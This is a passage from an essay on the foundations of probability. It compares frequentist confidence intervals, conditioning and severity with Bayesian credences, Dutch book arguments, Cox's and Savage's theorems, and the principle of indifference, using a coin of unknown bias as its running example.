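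Von Mises gives an example in which some data make a "90%" statement certain. A number x is drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, which is known to be at most 1. The rule is to state that θ lies between x and 10x. This is false only if x is less than a tenth of θ, so it is true 90% of the time. But if x is 0.1 or more, 10x is at least 1 and the statement can't be false. Von Mises called the statement "futile" for such data.

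The problem is worse when x is below 0.1. In those cases, the statement is always false if θ is 1, true half the time if θ is 0.5, and true 90% of the time if θ is 0.1 or less. So we can't replace the 90% with a correct figure unless we already know θ. The jelly beans are easier to deal with because the 100% and the 50% hold for every jar.

These cases show that a procedure can achieve its stated coverage on average while doing much better for some recognisable data and much worse for others. Frequentists reply by *conditioning* on the relevant feature, which means calculating the coverage only among repetitions that share it. For the jelly beans, this gives 100% or 50%, depending on whether the counts differ. Both are frequencies in a repeatable process, so the restriction allows them.

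The statistician David Cox made the case for conditioning in 1958 with an example involving two measuring instruments. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to decide which one to use, and reports the reading plus or minus 2 units. The interval contains the true value 95% of the time with the precise instrument and 68% of the time with the poor one, an average of about 82%. The laboratory knows which instrument it used, so the average is of no interest. In *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo treats the example as a warning to frequentists who judge a method only by its average performance. She argues that conditioning is compatible with frequentist principles when the aim is to learn about the world. She denies some statisticians' claim that anyone who conditions like this must also ignore data that could have been observed but were not, since that would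 mean giving up the sampling distribution, on which every error rate depends.

Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, notes that Bayesians have built part of their case since the 1960s on a few "classic" examples, and asks whether one of them is rigged. The jelly beans and von Mises's numbers are unusual in that the values that can occur depend on θ, so a single observation can rule out some values of θ completely. By contrast, ten tosses of a coin can give any number of heads from 0 to 10 unless θ is 0 or 1.

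That makes the coin's interval less odd, but it also leaves nothing useful to condition on. Among runs with nine or ten heads, the Clopper–Pearson interval always misses θ if θ is 0.5 and always contains it if θ is 0.95. A frequentist who suspects that 95% is the wrong figure for seven heads has no better one to offer.

### How researchers read confidence intervals

Many people who use confidence intervals ignore Neyman's warning. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. Respondents read about a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, then marked six statements as true or false. They were told that all, several or none might be correct. All six were false, because none followed from the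 professor's result.

The shares who accepted four of the statements were as follows:

| Statement, in shortened form | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean has a 95% probability of lying in the professor's interval | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| One may be 95% confident that the interval contains the mean | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repetitions the mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |
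| The hypothesis that the mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |

The first-years and the researchers both accepted about 3.5 of the six statements on average, although the first-years had never had a class on statistical inference. Only three researchers rejected all six. People who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better.

The statement about repetitions is wrong because the interval, not the mean, varies from one repetition to the next. But its wording is close to that of the correct statement, which the questionnaire left out, so some respondents may have read it carelessly rather than misunderstood the theory. The statement using the word "confident" is also a harsh test, since the name "confidence interval" invites that wording. Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents could have understood the statements in an unusual but correct sense. Morey,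 Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) defended the original conclusion against them in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. The survey is decent evidence that most researchers don't keep to Neyman's wording, but weaker evidence about how many of them draw wrong conclusions from data as a result.

Morey, Hoekstra and Rouder (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, think better teaching would not be enough. In a blog post of the same name, Morey (2014) remarked that Neyman himself had been very clear about what his theory could and couldn't support. The paper aimed to show that the theory, even correctly understood, is not a compelling account of inference.

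Their best-known example is a lost submarine. It is 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle, and two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. The interval between the bubbles contains the hatch when they come from opposite halves of the boat, which happens half the time, so it is a 50% confidence interval. If the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, they must come from opposite halves, so the interval certainly contains the hatch. If they are 1 metre apart, it contains the hatch only one time in nine. A rescuer who takes a narrow interval to mean a precise estimate would therefore most trust the intervals that are most often wrong.

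### A probability for the finished interval after all?

Scott Lee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention argued in two papers of February 2026 that frequentists can say more about a finished interval than Neyman allowed, without using priors. *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (Lee, 2026) starts with a patient who has just tested positive for flu. The test detects 75% of flu cases and gives a negative result to 98% of people without flu. In the patient's area, 10% of people have flu. Out of 10,000 people like her, 1,000 would have flu, and 750 of them would test positive, along with 180 of the 9,000 without flu. So 750 of the 930 positive results, or 81%, would be correct.

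The patient either has flu or doesn't, just as an interval either contains θ or doesn't. By Neyman's logic, her doctor should refuse to give a probability, but no sensible doctor would ignore the 81%. Lee adds that the same model gives a 95% probability that the interval contains θ, given only that someone used a 95% procedure, and a probability of 0 or 1, given the full data and the true θ. Lee sees no reason to allow only the second, which nobody is in a position to know.

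Lee is right that a frequentist can use a frequency to judge a single case, and the restriction doesn't forbid it. "The interval contains θ" is an outcome of a repeatable process, and the restriction doesn't require the outcome to lie in the future, so Neyman was stricter than he needed to be here. But the flu test doesn't carry over to the found coin, because the 81% depends on the 10% prevalence, which somebody established by testing a sample of people. The flu test is therefore comparable to drawing a coin from the bag, which isn't how the found coin was obtained.

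Suppose instead that the test gave the right result for 95% of people with flu and 95% of people without it. Believing the result would then be a 95% confidence procedure in Neyman's sense, because it would be right 95% of the time whether or not the patient had flu. But if 10% of 10,000 people tested had flu, there would be 950 correct positive results and 450 false ones, so only 68% of positive results would be right. If 1% had flu, only 16% would be right. A doctor who told every patient with a positive result that it was 95% certain would mislead most of them. To do better, the doctor would have to find out the prevalence.

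For cases where nobody knows the equivalent of a prevalence, Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, treats the confidence level as a forecast that the interval contains θ. Lee scores it like a weather forecast, by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the interval contains θ, 0 if it doesn't). Always saying "it contains θ", as Neyman recommended, amounts to forecasting 1, and for a 95% procedure the average penalty is 0.05. Always forecasting 0.95 lowers the penalty to 0.0475, and no other constant forecast does as well. Lee admits that Neyman may never have meant his statement as a forecast.

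If the data have a visible feature that changes the coverage by the same amount for every θ, Lee uses it to adjust the forecast. In Morey and colleagues' submarine example, the distance between the bubbles is such a feature. When they are 2.5 metres apart, the forecast falls from 50% to 33%. Adjusting for the distance each time cuts the average penalty from 0.25 to about 0.12. Lee can therefore avoid the example's absurd conclusions while relying only on frequencies. This approach is the older reply of conditioning, with a clear rule for when to use it.

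For the coin, the rule leads back to the original confidence level, because no feature of the head count changes the coverage equally for all θ. Even that level is not exact, since the coverage is 97.9% for a fair coin and 98.7% for one with a bias of 0.9. The most Lee can offer is "at least 95%", on the condition, described in his first paper, that the interval is viewed as one of many the procedure could have produced, without any particular numbers attached. But someone who wants to know whether θ lies between 0.35 and 0.93 cares about those particular numbers.

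### Severity

Ronald Fisher hoped to get a probability distribution for θ from the data alone, using what he called a fiducial argument. Neyman dismissed this argument as a set of mutually inconsistent assertions. Mayo's notion of *severity* is a less ambitious attempt to connect error rates with the case at hand. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well if the claim were false.

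The claim that θ is above 0.5 passes with a severity of 0.83. Fewer than seven heads would have agreed with the claim less well, and if the claim were only just false, with θ at 0.5, the probability of fewer than seven heads would be 83%. For smaller values of θ, it would be higher still. The same calculation gives a severity of 0.97 for the claim that θ is above 0.35, and only 0.35 for the claim that it is above 0.7. Seven heads in ten are therefore good grounds for saying θ is above 0.35, fair grounds for saying the coin favours heads, and poor grounds for saying θ is above 0.7, even though 0.7 is the best single estimate.

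Each of these figures is a probability of outcomes for a given θ, so severity satisfies the restriction. It depends on the number of heads that came up, unlike the 95% coverage, which the statistician chooses in advance. Like a p-value, it can also change with the rule for when to stop tossing. The 0.83 is not the probability that the coin favours heads, because the severities of opposite claims need not add up to 1. The opposite claim, that θ is 0.5 or less, has a severity of 0.05, so the two figures add up to 0.88.

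Severity can also be high for claims that are usually false. With Lee's original flu test, "this patient has flu" passes with a severity of 0.98 after a positive result, because 98% of people without flu test negative. But if only 1% of people have flu, only 27% of those who test positive have it. A defender of severity can reply that prevalence is itself a frequency, so a frequentist can combine it with the test result by Bayes's theorem. The defender can add that severity was only meant to measure how thoroughly a test has probed a claim. This position is consistent, but it means that when no prevalence is available, as with the found coin, we can't infer from a severity of 0.83 how often claims with that severity are true.

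## Probability as degree of belief

Someone who tosses the found coin ten times and gets seven heads may want to know how sure to be that it favours heads. Bayesians answer with a credence, a numerical degree of belief, which they call a probability. To justify that name, they have to explain how to measure a belief and why the measurements should follow the same axioms as frequencies.

### Measuring a belief

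In 1926, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey considered how to measure the strength of a belief. *The subjective theory*, a book chapter by the philosopher Donald Gillies, reviews the options he considered. Nobody has built an instrument, like a lie detector, that registers how strongly people believe things. Strength of feeling is a poor measure because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies, for example, is very sure that a slice of bread will nourish rather than poison him, yet he eats it without any feeling of conviction. Ramsey instead took the strength of a belief to be roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. A bet is a simple act that lets us express this as a number.

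Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next toss lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A person's credence in heads is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 60 cents means a credence of 0.6. She has to name the price before she knows whether she will be buying or selling, because otherwise she could gain by naming a low price as a buyer or a high price as a seller. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who arrived at the same theory independently and at almost the same time, used to collect such prices for Italian football matches from his students and the porter, who nearly always did best.

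Money is an awkward unit for measuring belief through bets, because large stakes frighten people and few will think hard about a bet for pennies. Ramsey wanted to replace money with utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. Gillies thinks this is virtually impossible to do properly and that moderate sums of money work well enough.

Comparing the belief with a random device avoids most of the trouble. Suppose someone can choose between two tickets with the same prize. One pays if the found coin favours heads, the other if a ball drawn from a well-mixed urn of 100 is red. If the urn has one red ball, she will probably take the coin ticket, and if it has 99, the urn ticket. Somewhere in between, she will be indifferent. If that happens at 80 red balls, her credence that the coin favours heads is 0.8. The size of the prize no longer matters because it is the same on both tickets.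 Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, compare such "standard events" to units like the centimetre. Their axioms require an exact match for every event, which is difficult for someone who can't tell whether she would switch at 78 balls or at 82. De Finetti admitted that exact credences are a fiction, but thought them useful as long as nobody takes the decimals too seriously.

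### Personal and objective Bayesians

Ramsey, de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage are *personal* (or subjective) Bayesians. They hold that a person's credences must be consistent with one another, but that two people with the same evidence may still differ without either being illogical. After the same seven heads, one person may have a credence of 0.6 that the coin favours heads and another 0.9, and neither has made a mistake. De Finetti summed up his position as "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", which *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* (D'Agostini, 1995) quotes as a provocative statement of the subjective view. On that view, an event's probability depends on what the person judging it knows, so it isn't a feature of the event itself.

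*Objective* Bayesians, such as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes, think that only one credence is right given a particular body of information. Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons sensibly about uncertain statements. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) lists his requirements for the robot, including that it must assign the same probabilities in any two settings where it has the same information.

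Ramsey had already attacked an older form of this idea, Keynes's view that people can perceive a logical relation of probability between two propositions. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relation, and suspected that others couldn't either, since they agreed so little about particular cases. This is a good objection to relying on intuition, but it doesn't apply to an objective Bayesian who can derive the right credence from stated principles. If Jaynes is right, a scientist can check a colleague's reported credence of 0.8 by redoing the derivation, whereas if de Finetti is right, she can check only that it is consistent with the colleague's other credences.

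### The Dutch book

Suppose a bettor's price is 60 cents for a ticket on heads and also 60 cents for a ticket on tails. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. One of them pays $1, so she loses 20 cents however the coin lands. With prices of 40 cents, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She is safe only if her two prices add up to $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a *Dutch book*. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the argument that philosophers have built on it, which runs roughly as follows:

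1. A person's credences are her betting prices.
2. If her prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens.
3. If there is such a set, a bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on her.
4. Anyone open to a sure loss is irrational.
5. So anyone whose credences break the axioms is irrational.

If someone's betting prices violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that guarantees them a loss. This is a theorem, and Hájek doesn't question it. But it doesn't show that obeying the axioms protects anyone, because people who obey them might also be open to a sure loss. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved that no Dutch book exists against prices that obey the axioms.

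The claim that credences are betting prices is much more doubtful, because a bet has to be settled. We can settle a bet on the next toss by looking, but no finite number of tosses proves that θ is above 0.5, so a ticket on that claim might never pay out. Hájek includes claims that nobody can verify or refute among the cases where price and credence differ, and Gillies doubts that bets can measure belief in a universal scientific law. This is awkward for Bayesians because the disputed probabilities are those of parameters and hypotheses. They can bet instead on, for example, whether more than half of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads. De Finetti preferred to talk about future tosses, and his notion of exchangeability lets him do so without treating θ as a real quantity. But a frequentist can point out that such a bet is on an outcome of a repeatable process, which already has a probability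 under the restriction, though an unknown one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a subtler problem, which it credits to Hedden. Suppose the bettor has a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails. She could look for a fair price p for the heads ticket by multiplying her possible gain, 1 − p, by her credence in heads, and her possible loss, p, by her credence in tails. The two results are equal when p is 50 cents. She would price the tails ticket the same way, and nobody could make a Dutch book against her on this toss. To reach 60 cents, she would have to multiply the loss by 0.4, one minus her credence in heads. Using 0.4 assumes that credences in heads and tails add up to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

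The step from a set of bets to an actual loss is also shaky. The bettor may never meet the bookmaker, and if she does, she can refuse to bet. Hájek remarks that anyone who goes to Venice could die a painful death there, but that possibility is little reason to stay away. Someone who would accept each of two bets on its own also need not accept both together. The encyclopedia's example is a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either bet, but he won't risk all $4 on both because he could lose his bus fare.

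Openness to a loss doesn't have to be irrational either. At the same prices, the bettor could also *sell* both tickets for $1.20, pay out $1 and be certain of a 20-cent gain. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He avoids the problem by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, so that obeying the axioms doesn't mean missing a sure gain. Even then, losing money is a practical failing. The philosopher David Christensen argued that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the axioms, breaking them would be unwise, but this wouldn't reveal any fault in the beliefs themselves.

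Defenders such as Brian Skyrms, following Ramsey, reply that the bookmaker only dramatises an inconsistency. A heads ticket and a tails ticket together always pay $1, yet the bettor values the pair at $1.20 and a dollar banknote at $1. I find this version, which needs no bookmaker, hard to resist for heads and tails. But it assumes that the value of the pair is the sum of the two prices, and it has harsh consequences in other cases. On stricter versions of the axioms, a mathematical truth must have probability 1, so someone who is only fairly confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, having never heard that it has been proved, also breaks them. I think the encyclopedia is right that, given idealised assumptions about how credences guide choices, a Dutch book exposes a defect in how a person evaluates options. Showing that the credences alone are irrational takes a further argument.

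These bets are all placed at one time, so they don't show how someone should change her mind after seeing seven heads. Bayesians usually require her new credence in a hypothesis to equal her old credence in it *given* seven heads. David Lewis supported this rule with a Dutch book whose bets are spread over time. Christensen objected that a husband and wife can hold opinions that together expose them to a sure loss, even though neither is irrational, and that the same may be true of one person's opinions on Monday and Tuesday. The case for updating beliefs by Bayes's theorem is therefore weaker than the case for obeying the axioms at a single time.

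### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox tried to reach the same conclusion without any betting. He asked what rules a system for reasoning with degrees of belief would have to follow if it met some requirements of common sense. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, summarises a later, tidied version of his assumptions. In plain words they are these:

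1. The degree of belief in a statement, given some information, is a single real number.
2. Logically equivalent statements get the same number, and no statement gets a higher number than a logical truth.
3. The number for "not A" depends only on the number for A, and never rises when that number rises.
4. The number for "A and B" depends only on the number for B and the number for A given B. The rule that combines them is continuous, and its result rises when either number rises (apart from cases of certain falsehood).
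5. Degrees of belief come so finely graded that chains of three of them approximate any three values from 0 to 1.

The numbers are therefore probabilities, or can be rescaled into probabilities. Someone who always used the squares of probabilities, for instance, would be following the same rules on a different scale.

Each of these assumptions has critics. If each belief is a single number, any two beliefs must be comparable, so a person must be surer that the found coin favours heads, surer that it will rain in Lisbon next Easter, or equally sure of both. Mark Colyvan objects to the treatment of equivalent statements because it presupposes classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Glenn Shafer rejects the use of single numbers and the rules for "not" and "and". The rule for "not" makes the number for "not A" depend only on the number for A. But a person with no evidence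 about a coin might want to give zero support both to "it favours heads" and to its denial, while a person with proof that it doesn't favour heads would give zero support to the claim and full support to its denial. Non-additive measures of support allow both assignments.

The demand for finely graded beliefs looks like a technicality, but the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proved that the theorem can fail without it. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, a paper first published in 1999, constructs a world with only 12 possibilities. Consider a chain of three degrees of belief, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Probabilities in a chain multiply, so it makes no difference which pair we combine first:

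- 3/5 with 5/11 gives 3/11, and 3/11 with 11/19 gives 3/19.
- 5/11 with 11/19 gives 5/19, and 3/5 with 5/19 gives 3/19.

Halpern weighted the 12 possibilities so that each of these four combinations occurs somewhere, but the whole chain never does. He then lowered the last result to slightly less than 3/19. The rule for "and" is still smooth and increasing, and the number for "not A" is still one minus the number for A. But the two ways of grouping now give different results, so no rescaling can turn these degrees of belief into probabilities.

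Paul Snow replied that Cox had noticed the gap and had assumed that grouping never matters. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern conceded the historical point but thought it made the problem worse. The assumption about grouping, together with smoothness, already implies that people combine beliefs by multiplying, up to a rescaling, and this is a large part of what Cox wanted to prove. Another repair is to add irrelevant possibilities to the original 12, such as the tosses of a fair coin, until the degrees of belief are fine enough. Halpern accepts that this works, but objects that it forces people to have beliefs about events they were never interested in. That seems to me a minor drawback, since anyone can imagine a coin being tossed in the next room, and the urn of 100 balls already required much the same.

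Terenin and Draper point out that versions of the theorem with the fine-grading assumption don't cover even a roll of two dice. They replace that assumption with one that the system must stay consistent if we consider the same event happening again. The foundations of objective Bayesianism then include a kind of repetition, though only a hypothetical one.

Van Horn doesn't assume that degrees of belief are numbers or finely graded. He requires that swapping equivalent statements, defining a new term or adding irrelevant information never changes how plausible a statement is, and that if A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then B is more plausible than A. These requirements are hard to object to, and they determine every probability exactly. The probability of A given X is the share of the cases allowed by X in which A is true.

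The result is of limited help with the coin. Suppose the statements are "toss 1 is heads", "toss 2 is heads" and so on up to toss 11, and we have no other information. All 2,048 possible sequences are then equally probable. Of these, 240 have seven heads in the first ten tosses, and in 120 of those toss 11 is also heads. The probability of another head is therefore one half, just as it would be after no heads or ten. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this way of counting because it makes learning from experience impossible. Van Horn holds that the background information must include whatever connects the tosses. That is reasonable, but we don't know how to write down those connections for the found coin.

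### Savage's argument from preferences

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives credences from choices between options whose results depend on uncertain events. It doesn't start with either credences or amounts of money. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. A rational person can rank any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
2. If two options have the same result when some event fails to happen, her preference between them depends only on what they bring if it does happen. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
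3. Which of two events she would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize.
4. She can divide the possibilities as finely as she likes, for instance by imagining a long series of coin tosses.
5. So she chooses as if she had one definite set of credences that obey the probability axioms, and preferred whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by those credences.

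Sosa and colleagues present a closely related system and draw the same conclusion about credences from it. The demand for a complete ranking is open to the same objection as Cox's use of single numbers. The claim about prizes fails when the event changes the prize's value, as rain changes the value of an umbrella.

The best-known objection that bears on credences is Daniel Ellsberg's challenge to the sure-thing principle. In 1961 he described an urn with 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather have a bet that pays $100 on red than one that pays $100 on black. If both bets also pay $100 on yellow, most people prefer "black or yellow", which they know covers 60 balls, to "red or yellow", which could cover anything from 30 to 90. Adding yellow changes both bets in the same way, so by the sure-thing principle nobody should switch from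 the red bet to the black one. No set of credences that obeys the axioms fits these choices either, because the first choice requires more credence in red than in black and the second requires the opposite.

Savage's defenders say the choices are a mistake, like an error in arithmetic, that people should correct once they see it. Savage corrected his own choices in a related puzzle by Maurice Allais. But Ellsberg reported that some people kept their choices after thinking them over, and I doubt they were all confused. They gave extra weight to knowing the urn's composition, and a frequentist similarly distinguishes a process with a known θ from one whose θ is unknown. If that caution is reasonable, rational preferences don't always reveal a single credence for each event.

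### Are frequentists projecting their ignorance?

Jaynes thought that frequentists commit what he called the *mind projection fallacy* by mistaking their own ignorance of how a coin toss will turn out for a property of the coin. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Probability is in the Mind* defends this view with several examples. In one, a machine flips coins and gets heads half the time, while a robot with very good eyes watches and predicts each result with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky argues that there is no "real" probability of heads, and that the robot's probability differs from ours because it has more information.

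A commenter on the essay adds Jaynes's picture of the physics, which is essentially Keller's chart of alternating strips, with heads coloured black and tails white. Anyone with ordinary instruments sees only grey, and the shade is that person's probability of heads.

But how often heads comes up over thousands of tosses depends on the pattern of the strips and on how the tosser's launches are spread across them, which are both physical facts. Someone who had never heard of the same-side effect that Bartoš and colleagues found would have expected coins to land on their starting side exactly half the time, but this ignorance didn't affect how the coins landed. Another commenter makes the same point in reply to Yudkowsky, saying that a coin may really land heads 80% of the time even if we have to assume 50% until we learn more.

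Jaynes's charge counts against people who think that a coin already in the air has a 50% probability built into it. Von Mises wasn't one of them, since he denied that a single toss has any probability. Bayesians can accept that stable frequencies exist. D'Agostini regards past frequencies as a useful way to *evaluate* a probability, provided we judge that the conditions will stay the same. Jaynes gives a good reason to distinguish ignorance from frequency, but doesn't show which of them should be called "probability".

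### What would make a credence a probability

If the arguments from bets, common sense and preferences were all sound, they would show that credences should obey the probability axioms. But shares of a field's area obey them too, so obeying the axioms doesn't settle what "probability" means. Credences that obey the axioms can also be far from the facts. Someone who is 90% sure of heads and 10% sure of tails on every toss of an ordinary coin breaks no axiom, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her on any single toss. But she will pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, which is worth 50 cents on average.

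To rule her out, Bayesians need a principle that connects credences to frequencies. A natural one is that someone who knows the long-run frequency of heads, and nothing else that bears on the next toss, should adopt that frequency as their credence in heads. Lewis defended a general version of this, stated in terms of objective chance, as the Principal Principle. It is very plausible, but it doesn't follow from the probability axioms. It also assumes that there is a frequency or chance for the credence to match, and there is no such frequency for the claim that the found coin's θ is above 0.5.

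A forecaster's track record could connect her credences to frequentist probability. Suppose that 80% of the claims to which she gives a credence of 0.8 turn out to be true. Because forecasting is a repeatable process, a frequentist can say that the probability of picking a true claim at random from that group is 0.8. But this probability describes her forecasts as a group rather than any single claim, and consistent credences don't guarantee such a record.

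A quantity need not be a frequency to deserve the name "probability." Tickets and urns provide a rough rule for measuring credences, so von Mises's argument that only repeatable phenomena have such a rule fails as it stands. But tickets and urns measure the person, so if two people have credences of 0.6 and 0.9 about the same coin, both measurements can be correct, whereas two correct measurements of the coin's weight have to agree.

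D'Agostini thinks that science needs the wider use anyway. Physicists routinely speak of a 95% probability that a particle's mass lies in some range, even when they believe that probability is a limiting frequency. His example is the gravitational constant. A physicist using the standard tables in 1994 could have given a 95% probability that it lay between 6.6709 and 6.6743 (times 10^−11, in standard units). Three new measurements then gave 6.7154, 6.6656 and 6.6685, all outside that range and inconsistent with one another. The probability that the constant lay in the range fell sharply, although the constant had presumably not changed. For D'Agostini, this is how a probability should behave when the evidence changes. A frequentist would take the same episode as a sign that the 95% was never a property of the constant.

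## A coin known only to be biased

In *Probability is in the Mind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a biased coin to contrast the two camps. You know only that the coin is biased, not which way or by how much. You toss it and cover it with your hand. Is the probability that it landed heads one half?

Yudkowsky's frequentist says the probability of heads can be anything except 0.5, because 0.5 would mean that this coin comes up heads half the time in an endless series of tosses, which you know is false. His Bayesian says it is one half, because the number describes your information, and nothing you know favours heads over tails. The Bayesian doesn't mind if you call the number something else, but insists that it obey the laws of probability, or you will make stupid bets. Almost two centuries earlier, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace also gave heads a probability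 of one half on the first toss of such a coin, as long as nobody knows which side it favours.

The two answers don't contradict each other, because the frequentist's is about θ and the Bayesian's is about credence in the result of one toss. You can be certain that θ isn't 0.5 and still be equally willing to bet on heads or tails. But the frequentist's answer, "anything except 0.5", doesn't help you decide how to bet if you have to.

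### Drawing the coin from a pool

Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky's frequentist repeats the wrong experiment. A frequentist could repeatedly draw a coin from a pool of biased coins, toss it once and put it back, rather than keep tossing the same coin. One commenter imagined a bag of 100 coins, each stamped with its percentage chance of heads, from 0 to 100 with 50 left out. In 10,000 rounds, each coin is drawn about 100 times. The coin stamped 30 gives about 30 heads, the coin stamped 70 gives about 70, and all the coins together give about 5,000. The probability of heads is then one half, even though no coin in the bag is fair. Reserving "probability" for repeatable processes allows this answer because the draw is part of the process being repeated.

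That is correct for the bag, but Yudkowsky's coin didn't come from one. A pool gives one half only if the biases in it average 0.5. If a press had bent all the coins the same way, 70% of the tosses might be heads. Knowing how someone made or chose the coins could justify assuming a balanced pool, but in Yudkowsky's example you don't know that. The commenter with the stamped coins argued that, without other information, we must treat a bias of 0.3 as just as likely as a bias of 0.7, and so on for every such pair. Another replied, fairly, that this looks like choosing a prior. The equal weights come from our ignorance, and the actual pool may be quite different, so a frequentist who argues this way is using the Bayesian's reason for answering one half.

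There is a way to get a real frequency of one half out of this very coin. Toss a second coin that you know to be fair, and use the result to decide whether to guess "heads" or "tails" for the covered one. The probability that your guess is right is

½ × θ + ½ × (1 − θ) = ½

whatever θ is. This needs no pool and no prior, and anyone can check it by repeating it. But it is the probability that a random guess is right, which isn't the probability that the covered coin shows heads. If you had already bet on heads, it would tell you nothing about your chances.

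### Two heads in a row

A Bayesian who gives a probability of one half to heads for this coin, and also for a fair coin, doesn't believe the same things about both. The difference appears with the second toss. For the fair coin, the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4. For the other coin, the Bayesian needs a prior for θ. The simplest is the uniform prior, which gives equal probabilities to equal stretches of the range from 0 to 1. (It gives a probability of zero to any exact value, including 0.5, so hearing that the coin is biased doesn't change it.) If the bias is θ, two heads have a probability of θ². Averaging this over the prior gives

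P(two heads) = ∫₀¹ θ² dθ = 1/3

| Result of two tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Two tosses are more likely to match with the coin of unknown bias than with the fair coin, because the first toss is evidence of which side the coin favours. Under the uniform prior, a ticket that pays $1 on two heads is worth 33 cents with this coin, compared with 25 cents with the fair one. In ten tosses, the same prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 10 equally probable, at 1/11. The probability of seven heads is therefore 0.091, compared with 0.117 for the fair coin.

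Other priors that treat heads and tails alike give different probabilities of two heads in a row. If θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the probability is (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 0.26. If θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, it is 0.41. Laplace gave a general formula for such pairs. If the two equally likely biases are (1 + α)/2 and (1 − α)/2, the probability of two heads is (1 + α²)/4. This approaches 1/4 when the coin is nearly fair and reaches 1/2 when it always lands on the same side. Symmetry between heads and tails therefore fixes the probability of heads on the first toss at 1/2, but allows the probability of two heads in a row to take any value above 1/4 and up to 1/2.

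### The principle of indifference

The Bayesian's probability of one half rests on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities if your evidence gives you no more reason to expect one than another. With a coin, you can easily check whether the evidence is balanced by swapping the words "heads" and "tails" in everything you know and seeing whether anything changes. The swap leaves "the coin is biased" unchanged, so heads and tails should get equal probabilities.

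Erik (2021), in a message to a mailing list about imprecise probability, turned this check into a definition. A coin is fair *to a person* who is willing to swap any bet on it for the same bet with heads and tails switched. On this definition, Yudkowsky's coin can be fair to you even though you know it is biased. Erik adds that willingness to swap implies a probability of one half only if you also avoid Dutch books.

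The principle is harder to apply to θ itself, because θ can take a continuous range of values and there is more than one way to describe them. You could describe the coin equally well by θ², the probability of two heads in a row. If you know nothing about θ, you know nothing about θ² either, so the principle seems to justify a uniform distribution over θ² just as well as one over θ. But the two distributions give different probabilities for the same event. A uniform distribution over θ gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below 0.5. A uniform distribution over θ² gives 1/4, because θ is below 0.5 exactly when θ² is below 0.25.

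In this case we can reject the distribution over θ², since it makes the probability of heads on the first toss 2/3 and so breaks the symmetry between the two sides. But symmetry doesn't always single out one prior. Let d be the distance between θ and 0.5, and suppose the coin is equally likely to favour either side. Spreading credence evenly over d gives the uniform prior for θ and a probability of 1/3 for two heads, while spreading it evenly over d² gives 3/8. Both priors treat heads and tails alike, and Yudkowsky's example gives us no basis for choosing between them.

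The same difficulty arises in climate science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions that ice in clouds can be described by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls. These capture essentially the same thing, but one goes up as the other goes down, so a scientist who spreads credence evenly over residence times spreads it unevenly over fall rates. Sometimes there isn't even an obvious list of possibilities to spread credence over. The philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste.

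Jon Williamson, who defends a version of the principle, replies that the language we use to describe a problem already contains some of our evidence. This may be true of a physicist who has studied how bent coins land and has a reason to prefer one description of their bias. The reply doesn't help someone who has only heard that the coin is biased. For that person, a probability of 1/2 for heads on the first toss is much better justified than a probability of 1/3 for two heads.

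### An interval instead of a number

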